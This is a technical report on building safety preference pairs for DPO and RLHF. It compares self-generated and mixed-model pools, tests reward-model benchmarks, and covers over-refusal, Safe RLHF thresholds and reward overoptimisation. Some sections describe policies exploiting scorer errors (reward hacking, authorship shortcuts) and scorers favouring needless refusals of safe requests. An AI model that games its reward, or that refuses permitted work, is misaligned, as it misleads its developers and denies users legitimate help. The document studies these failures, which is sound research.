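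Another gap in the mechanism study is that its loss curves and classifier score distributions compare self-generated pairs with direct GPT-4o pairs, not with the filtered mixed pools that a developer would be more likely to use. If adding stronger models simply made the shortcut easier, the eleven-model pool should have done worse than the six-model pool. It did better for four of the six policies, by 15 points for one and 14 for another.

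The reward model's errors might explain part of the mixed pools' disadvantage. Responses from one model tend to be similar in length, formatting and tone, so a bias toward any of these has less effect on which response is chosen. Responses from eleven models vary more, so a reward model that scores confident answers higher, for example, could more often mark a confident harmful answer as chosen. The policy would then learn from a wrong label rather than from clues about which model wrote each response. The description of the pools doesn't name the reward model or report how often its safety labels were right, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

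### Three controls that didn't close the gap

The team tried to find the cue by removing likely candidates for it from the pairs that matched the dataset's chosen responses with the policy's own rejected ones. Before these removals, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B was 51%.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length on both sides | 49% |
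| Stray markers and list symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt | 53% |

The policy's responses to the safety prompts were considerably longer than the dataset's, so length was an obvious possible explanation. To control for formatting, the team deleted role labels, bullet symbols and empty-input markers that the policy had produced. To control for relevance, the team had GPT-4 rate how closely each response addressed its prompt and kept only pairs with equal ratings.

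None of the changes helped much. With 100 test prompts, even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. The length control was also fairly weak, because it matched only the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses. If half the chosen responses were 100 tokens longer than the rejected ones they were paired with and half were 100 tokens shorter, the averages would match even though every pair differed in length.

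A stricter control is to cut both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for general chat requests. On UltraFeedback's ready-made responses, truncation raised the length-controlled win rate after DPO from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama 3 model. A Llama 3 model trained on its own responses gained less, from 65.9% to 70.4%, and its ordinary win rate fell.

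This fits the idea that length skews a policy's training more when other models wrote the responses. But the model in the self-generated setup was an instruction-tuned release that started from a much higher level, so it may have had less to gain. Cutting the responses also makes the opening words a larger part of the training signal, which the researchers regard as the main benefit. Neither study applied the stricter cut to the safety pairs, so length may still be part of the explanation.

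Problems with the labels themselves could also explain why the controls failed. Evening out length or formatting doesn't make a pair of refusals teach refusal. The relevance filter doesn't either, since a harmful answer and a refusal can both address the prompt.

### How large is the effect, and is it safer behaviour?

The case against direct pairing is strong. For every policy, all three versions of direct pairing led to an attack success rate at least 29 points higher than the self-generated pool did, a gap far larger than chance would produce with 100 test prompts. But the table doesn't include the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether direct pairing made them more harmful or only failed to make them safer.

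The case against filtered mixed pools is weaker. For Qwen-2-7B, the eleven-model pool led to 30 successful attacks and the self-generated pool to 27. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 12 points. The difference between these pools exceeds its margin of error only for the two Llama models. With the six-model pool in place of the eleven-model pool, the difference exceeds its margin for three of the six policies.

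The same pool came out ahead for all six policies, which is some evidence that it is better. If the pools were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all the policies were tested on the same 100 prompts. The margins also leave out the variation from retraining the same policy with a different random seed.

Another measure in the same paper gives the opposite ranking. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrases.

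| Policy | Own pool, keyword measure | Eleven-model pool, keyword measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 28% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 61% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 56% |

The eleven-model pool is safer for five policies and ties for the sixth. Keyword matching is a crude test, though. After training on the six-model pool, 89% of Mistral-7B-v0.1's answers contained none of the listed phrases, yet GPT-4o gave only 3% of them the top harmfulness grade. Most of those answers must have been evasive, useless or unusual refusals.

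The paper's sample answers suggest how phrasing could cause the reversal. Asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the policy trained on the eleven-model pool began with an apology and said it couldn't do the task. The policy trained on the self-generated pool called the instruction inappropriate for the platform and offered no help. Both refused, but a list of stock phrases would catch the apology more easily. Training on the eleven-model pool may have made the wording of refusals more conventional without making refusals more common.

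GPT-4o's grades are therefore the better evidence, but they also have a cut-off problem, because an answer graded 4 counts as safe even if it contains some useful harmful detail. The average grades avoid the cut-off and show a smaller effect for some models. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the average was 1.30 with the self-generated pool and 1.32 with the eleven-model pool, and for Qwen-2-7B it was 2.39 and 2.46. The difference was larger for Llama-2-7B, at 1.88 and 2.53. GPT-4o also wrote some of the responses in the eleven-model pool. Any leniency towards its own style would have favoured that pool, so this bias can't explain why the self-generated pool did better.

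A policy that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a policy has learned to tell harmful requests from safe ones. The paper reports no over-refusal test, so the safest policies in the table might also be the ones that most often refuse harmless questions. The general benchmarks can't rule this out, because the team ran them on policies trained on UltraFeedback prompts, while the attack results come from policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The two tables therefore don't show that any one policy was both safer and equally capable.

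### Do other training runs show the same pattern?

Later studies have tested parts of the explanation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, asked whether pairs that a policy fits easily make it less safe, without changing who wrote the responses. They took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and estimated how strongly the policy connected each response with its prompt. The measure was mutual information,

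I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x),

where H(y) is the model's average uncertainty about the next token when it can't see the prompt x, and H(y | x) is its average uncertainty when it can. A high value means that the prompt makes the text much more predictable.

The researchers split the pairs in half by the difference in mutual information between the chosen and rejected responses, then trained 7B Qwen and Mistral models on each half. Training on the half with larger differences produced wider margins during DPO but less safe policies. The Mistral model trained on the half with smaller differences did 1.28% better on StrongReject, which tests responses to harmful requests, and 4% better on XSTest, which includes safe requests that look dangerous. These results support the warning about pairs that are too easy to fit. But the differences are much smaller than the 40-point gap in *More is Less*, which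 suggests that ease of fitting alone doesn't explain that gap.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared external and self-generated training text and also measured over-refusal. They trained five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from a single dataset, in three ways:

- imitating safe answers from a 70-billion-parameter model
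- imitating the model's own answers, with refusals that the researchers had prompted it to write and then filtered with a guard classifier
- having the model write new answers throughout training, while a frozen copy of it with extra safety instructions supplied target probabilities for every token.

Training on new answers gave the best balance between safety and reasoning. The largest reported gains were 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The method doesn't use preference pairs, so the size of these gains doesn't carry over to DPO.

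The study does suggest that a policy's own text is most useful at the start of answers to harmful requests. The frozen copy disagreed with the untrained model mainly in the first ten tokens of these answers, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly", which largely commit the model to helping. Training on the model's own earlier refusals still left much of this disagreement in place. Using the model's own text was therefore not enough by itself, and it also mattered that the model trained on what it was currently writing. The self-generated DPO pairs in *More is Less* were a fixed set, so that policy also trained on increasingly old examples of its own writing.

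A more direct test would keep the mixed pool but require both responses in a pair to come from the same model. With eleven models and several responses from each, a developer could take the best and worst from GPT-4o for one prompt and the best and worst from a Llama model for another. The dataset would stay varied, but authorship would no longer predict which response was chosen. If policies trained on these pairs were as safe as those trained on self-generated pairs, the authorship shortcut would be the likely cause of the safety gap. If they were less safe, the cause would more likely be the policy's unfamiliarity with the text, or scoring errors.

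### When the policy rarely refuses

A policy can learn to refuse from a self-generated pool only if it sometimes refuses already. A policy that refuses 1% of harmful requests produces at least one refusal in about 5% of pools of five. In the other 95%, every candidate complies, and the reward model can only choose the least harmful answer. The policies in *More is Less* had already trained on 50,000 safety examples before DPO, so their pools may have contained more refusals than those of a model without such training.

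Developers can get around this without another author by asking the policy to refuse. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small language model, compared human-written refusals with refusals from the fine-tuned model itself as the chosen responses in safety pairs. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) induced the model to refuse.

The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training towards them made the model refuse more often overall and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. The self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without either effect. This supports the case for self-generated text and covers over-refusal, which the attack success rates don't measure, though it is one team's account of one model.

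However, the instruction has to succeed in inducing refusals. Fu and colleagues measured this with the "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which an added instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. Across three instructions and three models, the rate ranged from 9% to 78%. Within each model, a higher rate led to less harmful behaviour after training, with no corresponding rise in over-refusal. A developer can measure the rate before training and discard instructions that rarely change the answer.

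Training on self-generated pairs can also fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts at safety training a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO. One attempt took its pairs from an existing collection of harmful material, and another used pairs the model had generated itself. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

The problem wasn't visible in the training figures, because DPO could fit the pairs almost perfectly without changing the model's actual answers. The developers attribute this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. In *More is Less*, the combination of near-zero loss and poor safety appeared to result from using responses written by different models, but the Portuguese model shows that good training figures can accompany unsafe behaviour even when the policy wrote the pairs.

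## Can a reward model tell which response is less harmful?

A reward model can usually identify the less harmful response when one response refuses and the other openly gives the harmful help. The better reward models score the refusal higher in more than 95% of such pairs. They are less reliable when both responses refuse, when a response warns the user and then helps, and when a safe request sounds dangerous. Even when the ranking is correct, the least harmful response in a pool may still be harmful.

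### Four judgements behind one score

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages in secret. To rank the responses to this and similar requests, a scorer has to make several judgements:

- It has to recognise that the request is harmful, so that refusing is better than helping.
- It has to notice real help in a response that opens with a warning.
- It has to decide between refusals, for example by scoring one that explains itself above a curt one.
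- When a safe request sounds dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, it has to score an answer above a refusal.

A reward model can be good at one kind of harm comparison and bad at another, and four benchmarks test different kinds. RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) pairs refusals with harmful answers and also includes safe requests, where the refusal is the wrong choice. RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2024) covers both harmful and safe requests and varies the writing style. RMB (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) compares responses that can differ by small degrees. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) compares one refusal with three answers that comply.

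| Safety test | Response that should score highest | Chance level | Penalises refusal of safe requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A refusal or an answer, depending on the request | 50% | Yes |
| RM-Bench | The same, with each response in three styles | 50% | Yes |
| RMB, pairs | The response GPT-4 graded as better on harmlessness | 50% | No |
| RMB, lists | The best-graded response, against at least two others | 33% or less | No |
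| RewardBench 2 | The only refusal among four responses | 25% | No |

None of them gives a separate score for responses that warn and then comply.

### Two opposite faults with the same average

RM-Bench has the clearest results on over-refusal. Its safety test contains 157 safe requests that sound alarming and 284 harmful requests. For the safe requests, the correct response is an answer from GPT-4o, and the wrong one is a refusal from GPT-4o with over-cautious instructions. For the harmful requests, the correct response is a refusal from GPT-4o, and the wrong one is a harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model. The table shows how often each of five scorers ranked the correct response higher. The "elaborate" columns cover comparisons in which the wrong response was longer or had more formatting.

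| Scorer | Harmful requests, same style | Harmful requests, elaborate harmful answer | Safe requests, same style | Safe requests, elaborate refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.8% | 97.2% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 97.7% | 95.9% | 80.9% | 65.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 97.8% | 92.3% | 79.6% | 49.0% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 99.1% | 99.7% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
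| Tulu 2.5 13B, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 29.8% | 10.1% | 94.3% | 77.1% |

The last two are chat models, whose implicit DPO rewards served as scores. Their overall safety accuracies are close, at 65.2% and 62.3%, but they make opposite errors. StableLM usually scores a refusal higher, even when the request is safe, while the Tulu model usually scores an answer higher, even when the request is harmful. Preference pairs labelled by StableLM would teach a policy to refuse too much, and pairs labelled by the Tulu model would teach it to comply with harmful requests.

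The three dedicated reward models are much better at recognising harmful answers than at accepting safe ones. InternLM2-7B-Reward's accuracy on safe requests falls to chance when the refusal is more elaborate than the answer. More elaborate responses also mislead weaker reward models on harmful requests. Liu and colleagues tested one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. When the harmful answer was more elaborate than the refusal, this model scored the refusal higher only 8.3% of the time.

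Responses to harmful requests may also be easier to judge in the benchmark than in a real pool. A refusal is often recognisable from its first few words, and the refusals and harmful answers came from different models. GPT-4o later rewrote both to make the shorter and plainer versions, which probably removed some of the difference. The Skywork model scored by far the highest on safety, with 95.7%, compared with 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code.

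### When the difference is a matter of degree

RMB removes much of this easy contrast. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,021 prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, in 12 categories, and gathered responses from 14 language models to these and other prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features of a good response and then graded every response on a five-point scale. The team kept only pairs whose grades differed by less than 2.5, so some pairs contain two harmless responses of different quality. They point out that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, whereas a message about self-harm also calls for care.

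People also find it harder to judge which response is less harmful. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 78.0% of sampled harmlessness pairs, compared with 89.1% agreement on RewardBench's pairs, so part of any scorer's apparent error on harmlessness is disagreement over the correct label.

| Scorer | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
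| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 66.3% | 49.7% |

The Skywork model distinguishes refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly, but its choices differ from about a quarter of the labels here. The choices of ArmoRM, which Xiao and colleagues used to build their preference pairs, differ from a third of them. GPT-4o may rank first partly because it is similar to the GPT-4 model that wrote the labels. Some LLM judges also declined to pick a response because their safety training made them avoid the subject.

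Accuracy also varied widely by topic. All the scorers were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. When a scorer does worse than chance, pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses in a pool makes the labels worse, as an earlier section showed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a reward model to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well. Among the ten best models, they report a correlation of −0.57 between rankings on the two goals. But the conflict is probably weaker than this number suggests. Across all 19 models in the main results, the correlation between pairwise accuracy on helpfulness and on harmlessness is about +0.7, because weak models tend to be weak at both. Selecting the ten best can itself create a negative correlation, since a model that is mediocre at one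 goal makes the top ten only if it is good at the other. The result still matters to a developer choosing among strong reward models, because the most accurate on helpfulness may not be the most accurate on harmlessness.

### One refusal against three harmful answers

RewardBench 2 uses 450 safety prompts, each with one refusal and three responses that comply. To get a prompt right, the scorer has to rank the refusal above all three. If a scorer ranked the refusal above each compliant response 96% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get 88% of the prompts right.

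Among the leading scorers in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was the most accurate on safety, at 96.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average over all subjects, scored 96.7%. General models acting as judges did somewhat worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 88.1%. Some of that gap may come from the test's format, because judges often gave several responses the same rating, which earned only partial credit. The providers' content filters may also have blocked some prompts.

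These high scores don't show that a model avoids rewarding needless refusals. Since the correct response is always a refusal, a scorer that always preferred refusals would get 100%. The harmful answers may also be unusually easy to spot. Most recent models refused the prompts, so Malik and colleagues had to get many of the compliant answers from deliberately unsafe models or by instructing ordinary models to misbehave. Responses sampled from a single policy are likely to look more alike.

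A reward model with a high overall average can also have a weaker safety score. The team trained reward models from several base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Among those trained on both of the team's preference datasets, the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had the highest average, 73.3%, and the lowest safety score, 79.8%. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8% and scored 89.6% on safety.

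### Does a good benchmark score lead to better results?

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 also tend to pick better responses in best-of-N sampling, at least on general tasks. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. The seven tasks covered mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions, but not harmlessness.

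The results were different when the reward model was used during training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO and measured its average score on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 54.1 |
| Nine built on Tulu models, with familiar prompts | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

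The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy, though they were also the best of the 17 at best-of-N. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the model each reward model was based on. Among the nine that worked, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

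In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used reward model scores to build DPO pairs, which neither experiment above did. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models score them all. For each reward model, they used the highest-scored response as the chosen one and the response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one, with the same ranks for all nine. They then trained a policy on each dataset with DPO and entered the nine policies in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

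The starting model had an Arena score of 1178. The policy trained with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216, which means it would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the starting model. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored 1172 to 1176, no better than the starting model. One of the four was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had done well on RM-Bench's safety test.

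Among these top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on the team's own benchmark, PPE, which uses real votes from Chatbot Arena. The team reports a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the ranking of benchmarks is uncertain. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the result slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

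Harmlessness wasn't one of those areas, because the team had removed potentially harmful conversations from both the benchmark and the training prompts. RM-Bench and RMB provide some direct evidence on safety. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward model accuracy and the performance of PPO-trained policies on mathematics, code and safety tests combined, but with only four reward models and a p-value of 0.07. In RMB, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five responses and found a positive relation between RMB rankings and results on several outside tests, including the harmful prompts of AdvBench, but they trained no policies. A developer therefore has some reason to expect that a reward model that judges safety more accurately will select safer responses, but little evidence on how much safer the trained policy will be.

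### Which refusals do people prefer?

A refusal can be safe and still differ in how it treats the user. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of responding:

- a direct refusal with no explanation
- a refusal that gives its reasons
- a refusal that redirects the user to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on
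- full compliance.

The 480 participants read a request and a motive the researchers had assigned them. For example, one request was for classic jokes, and the motive was either to use them in a light-hearted book or to rework them into something offensive. Participants then read a prepared response and rated it for helpfulness, frustration and other reactions, giving a total of 3,840 evaluations.

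Participants preferred full compliance whether their assigned motive was benign or malicious, so user satisfaction alone is a poor guide to harmlessness. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best, and it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. All the participants were in the United States, and they were playing a role, so people with real malicious aims might react differently.

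Zheng and colleagues then scored all five kinds of response with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals, and several scorers ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Training on such scores would make a policy less likely to give the refusals that users liked most.

The low scores aren't necessarily mistakes. The team defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague response that doesn't disclose that the model is holding something back. A developer who values openness might reasonably prefer a refusal that gives its reasons, which participants rated well for transparency. Whether a scorer should reward partial compliance is therefore a decision about how the policy should behave, and a developer who relies on an off-the-shelf reward model may not know which behaviour its scores favour.

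A more serious problem was that two of the reward models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model, ranked full compliance first for requests that look harmful, whatever the motive behind them. On RewardBench 2, however, QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks the refusal first for 95.8% of safety prompts. The two results are compatible because the prompts and responses differ. GPT-4o wrote the fully compliant responses for Zheng and colleagues under instructions to maintain ethical standards, so some may have contained little real harm. Still, QRM-Gemma-2-27B favoured compliance on these sensitive requests despite its high benchmark score.

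### Answers that warn and then help

Partial compliance sounds cooperative but withholds the dangerous details. A response can also call the request illegal or unwise and then give working instructions. To judge either one correctly, a scorer has to assess what the user could do with the content rather than rely on tone.

Some scorers ranked partial compliance below a flat refusal even though neither gives usable help, which suggests that scorers may rely on tone. The evidence on warnings followed by help is less direct. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed less often on RMB's finer distinctions than on RewardBench's plain choices between refusal and harm. The keyword test in *More is Less* would count a response as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, even if it then gave harmful instructions. A later section covers a study of safety judges. The effect of misjudging safety depends on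 how the developer combines safety with helpfulness.

### How a combined score can choose a harmful answer

Take the request about a partner's messages again, with four invented responses. A judge grades each for helpfulness and safety from 1 to 10.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 9 | 2 |
| B: a warning, then most of the instructions | 8 | 4 |
| C: a refusal with reasons and advice on talking to the partner | 4 | 9 |
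| D: "I can't help with that." | 1 | 10 |

The developer combines the grades into one score:

score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety.

The weight w decides which responses best-versus-worst pairing selects.

| w | A | B | C | D | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 | D | A |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | C | A |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 | B | D |
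| 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | A | D |

When the weight w is 0.6 or 0.8, the policy learns to prefer instructions for spying on someone over a refusal. The judge correctly gave both harmful answers low safety grades, but their helpfulness outweighed the harm. C scores highest when w is between 0.25 and about 0.56.

Suppose the judge mistakes the warning in B for a refusal and grades its safety 7 instead of 4. At w = 0.4, B scores 7.4 and beats C. The developer would have to lower w below one third to keep B from being chosen.

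But a low weight on helpfulness can make a refusal outscore a good answer to a safe request. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process. A good answer gets 9 for helpfulness, but the judge gives it only 6 for safety because of the word "kill". A refusal gets 1 for helpfulness and 10 for safety. The answer scores higher overall only if w is above one third. With these two grading errors, no single weight gives the right result on both requests.

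A conventional reward model has no visible w. It learns a trade-off from the comparisons its developers collected, and that trade-off can vary between kinds of request. Some scoring formulas leave out safety. HelpSteer2's goodness score, for instance, combines helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so harm affects the score only if it influenced one of those ratings.

### Pools with no safe response, or no unsafe one

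The example included both refusals and harmful answers. A policy that rarely refuses a certain kind of harmful request will often produce pools with no refusals, and a scorer will still rank the responses in them. Suppose the safety grades in one such pool are as follows.

| Response | Safety grade | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions with two errors | 4 | Chosen |
| Instructions that omit one step | 3 | – |
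| Full instructions with a brief warning | 3 | – |
| Full instructions | 2 | – |
| Full instructions with advice on avoiding detection | 1 | Rejected |

The ranking is correct, but the chosen response is still harmful. DPO then raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The policy might learn to omit advice on avoiding detection, which would be an improvement, or to write vaguer instructions, but neither response contains a refusal it could learn from.

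A high score from an ordinary reward model means only that a response ranked above its alternatives, all of which may have been harmful. The margin of 3 can't reveal this problem, but an absolute limit, such as the LLM-jp-4 team's minimum safety grade, can if the grades mean the same thing on every prompt.

If a policy has had good safety training, most of its pools may contain nothing but refusals. The reward model then ranks the refusals by their other differences, so "I can't help with that" might lose to a refusal with an apology, an explanation and a list of support services. Training on such pairs could teach the policy to refuse more considerately, which the participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* would probably have liked, but it could equally teach the policy to lecture or to add headings to its refusals.

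Pairs in which both responses refuse don't teach the policy when to refuse. If a safety dataset contains thousands of them, its size is a poor measure of how much the policy could learn about harm. A developer can count the pairs in which one response is safe and the other isn't, and report the all-refusal pairs separately. When every response in a pool is harmful, the developer can either drop the prompt or add a refusal, for instance by instructing the policy to refuse, as in *Index SLM Technical Report*.

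### The case for two scores

Many of these problems come from forcing helpfulness and harm into one number. Dai, Pan and colleagues proposed keeping them apart in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also mark each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R, and the safety labels train a second network, the cost model C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Reinforcement learning then aims to

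maximise average R, while keeping average C below a limit.

The training algorithm maximises R − λC. The multiplier λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below, so the weight on safety adjusts during training.

*Safe RLHF* uses the two scores as training signals, but the same idea works for building DPO pairs:

```
safe = responses whose safety score passes the threshold
if safe is empty:
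    skip the prompt, or add a refusal
chosen = most helpful response in safe
if any response fails the threshold:
    rejected = least safe response
else:
    rejected = least helpful response in safe
```

In the example about a partner's messages, only C and D meet a safety threshold of 8. C is the more helpful of the two, so it becomes the chosen response, and A becomes the rejected one. Helpfulness cannot make up for A's low safety grade. The rule also identifies pools with no safe response. On an ordinary safe request, where every response passes, the rejected response is the least helpful one, often a needless refusal.

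With separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer can also use a different scorer for each. In RMB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on helpfulness and GPT-4o on harmlessness. If over-refusal becomes a problem, the developer can change the threshold and rebuild the pairs from the stored scores without retraining a reward model.

The extra control requires human annotators to make two comparisons for every pair instead of one. If separate networks produce the scores, scoring 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts takes 320,000 passes instead of 160,000. The threshold also requires a safety score with a fixed meaning across prompts. Ordinary comparison training doesn't provide one, so *Safe RLHF* adds the safe and unsafe labels. A guard classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can also provide such a score.

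A reward model's separate scores may also fail to measure different things. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the safety test. In mathematics and code, right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

Separate scores don't correct a wrong safety grade either. In the earlier example, the judge gave the misleading answer B a 7 for safety and the harmless answer C, about a frozen process, a 6. A threshold of 8 excludes both, so the policy learns to refuse the programmer, while a threshold of 6 admits both, and B is chosen because it is more helpful than C. No threshold works, just as no weight did, because the judge ranked a harmful answer as safer than a harmless one.

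## What goes wrong when the scorer that labelled the pairs is used again?

Each further use of the scorer selects for the same errors that shaped the pairs. Training on those pairs has already moved the policy towards responses that the scorer overrates, so the next stage starts with more of them to choose from. A different scorer would also have faults, but mostly different ones. The harm depends on how the scorer is reused. As a training reward or a selector, it can still improve the policy until its errors outweigh the gains. If it is used as an evaluator, it can't reveal its own errors. Using it to label data for a new reward model has sometimes helped.

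### Why the errors add up

In the simplest case, one reward model supplies the reward r for two training stages. The first stage starts from the original model π₀ and has a KL penalty of strength β₁. The developer then takes the result, π₁, as the starting point and reference model for a second stage with penalty β₂. The exact solution from the first section applies twice:

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β₁)

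π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · e^(r(y)/β₂) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y) · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Together the two stages act like a single stage with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

With β = 0.5 in both stages, the developer ends up with the policy that β = 0.25 would have produced in one.

Suppose the reward model adds one point to any response that contains an apology, whatever its quality, and 5% of the original model's responses contain one. If apologies are unrelated to everything else that affects the score, each stage with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of an apology by e², or about 7.4. The share of responses with an apology rises to 28% after the first stage and 74% after the second. It would have stayed at 28% if the second stage had used a different reward model without this bonus.

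The same reasoning applies to errors in general. If one reward model labels the pairs and a different one is used afterwards, the final policy depends on the sum of their scores. Quality counts twice in that sum, while the two errors partly cancel. If each model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with quality and their errors are independent and equally large, the sum has a correlation of 0.81. Using the same reward model twice leaves the correlation at 0.7.

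The KL penalty doesn't warn the developer, because in the second stage it measures the distance from π₁, not from π₀. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a stage with penalty β moves the policy by s²/(2β²) nats. The two stages together move it by

(s²/2) · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂)².

When β₁ = β₂, both stages show the same divergence, and the final policy's divergence from the original model is four times as large. More generally, the square root of the final divergence is the sum of the square roots of the two stages' divergences.

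These formulas describe policies that reach the exact optimum, but real reinforcement learning usually stops earlier. DPO follows the formulas even less closely, because it learns from a finite set of pairs and never receives the sizes of the scores. The formulas give the direction of the effect, but a developer can't calculate its size for a real pipeline from the β values alone.

### Reinforcement learning with the same reward

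Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as training moves a policy away from its starting point. Human ratings at that scale would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The team used its labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in the large model's score followed

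- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, even though the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty didn't improve the large model's score at a given distance, so in this experiment the penalty worked much like stopping earlier.

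The second curve gives a rough idea of how much harm reuse could do. Suppose a developer stops the first stage exactly at the peak and gives the second stage the same KL allowance, measured from its new reference model. If the scores are normally distributed, the distances add, and the final policy is twice as far from the starting model as the peak. The gain there is 2 × (1 − log 2), or 61%, of the gain at the peak, whatever the values of a and b. The second stage would therefore undo about two-fifths of the first stage's improvement while the reward kept rising. This is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to single training runs.

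A policy can also overoptimise in DPO, before any reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, often before the end of the first pass through the data. A policy trained with DPO may therefore be at or past its peak quality when reinforcement learning starts.

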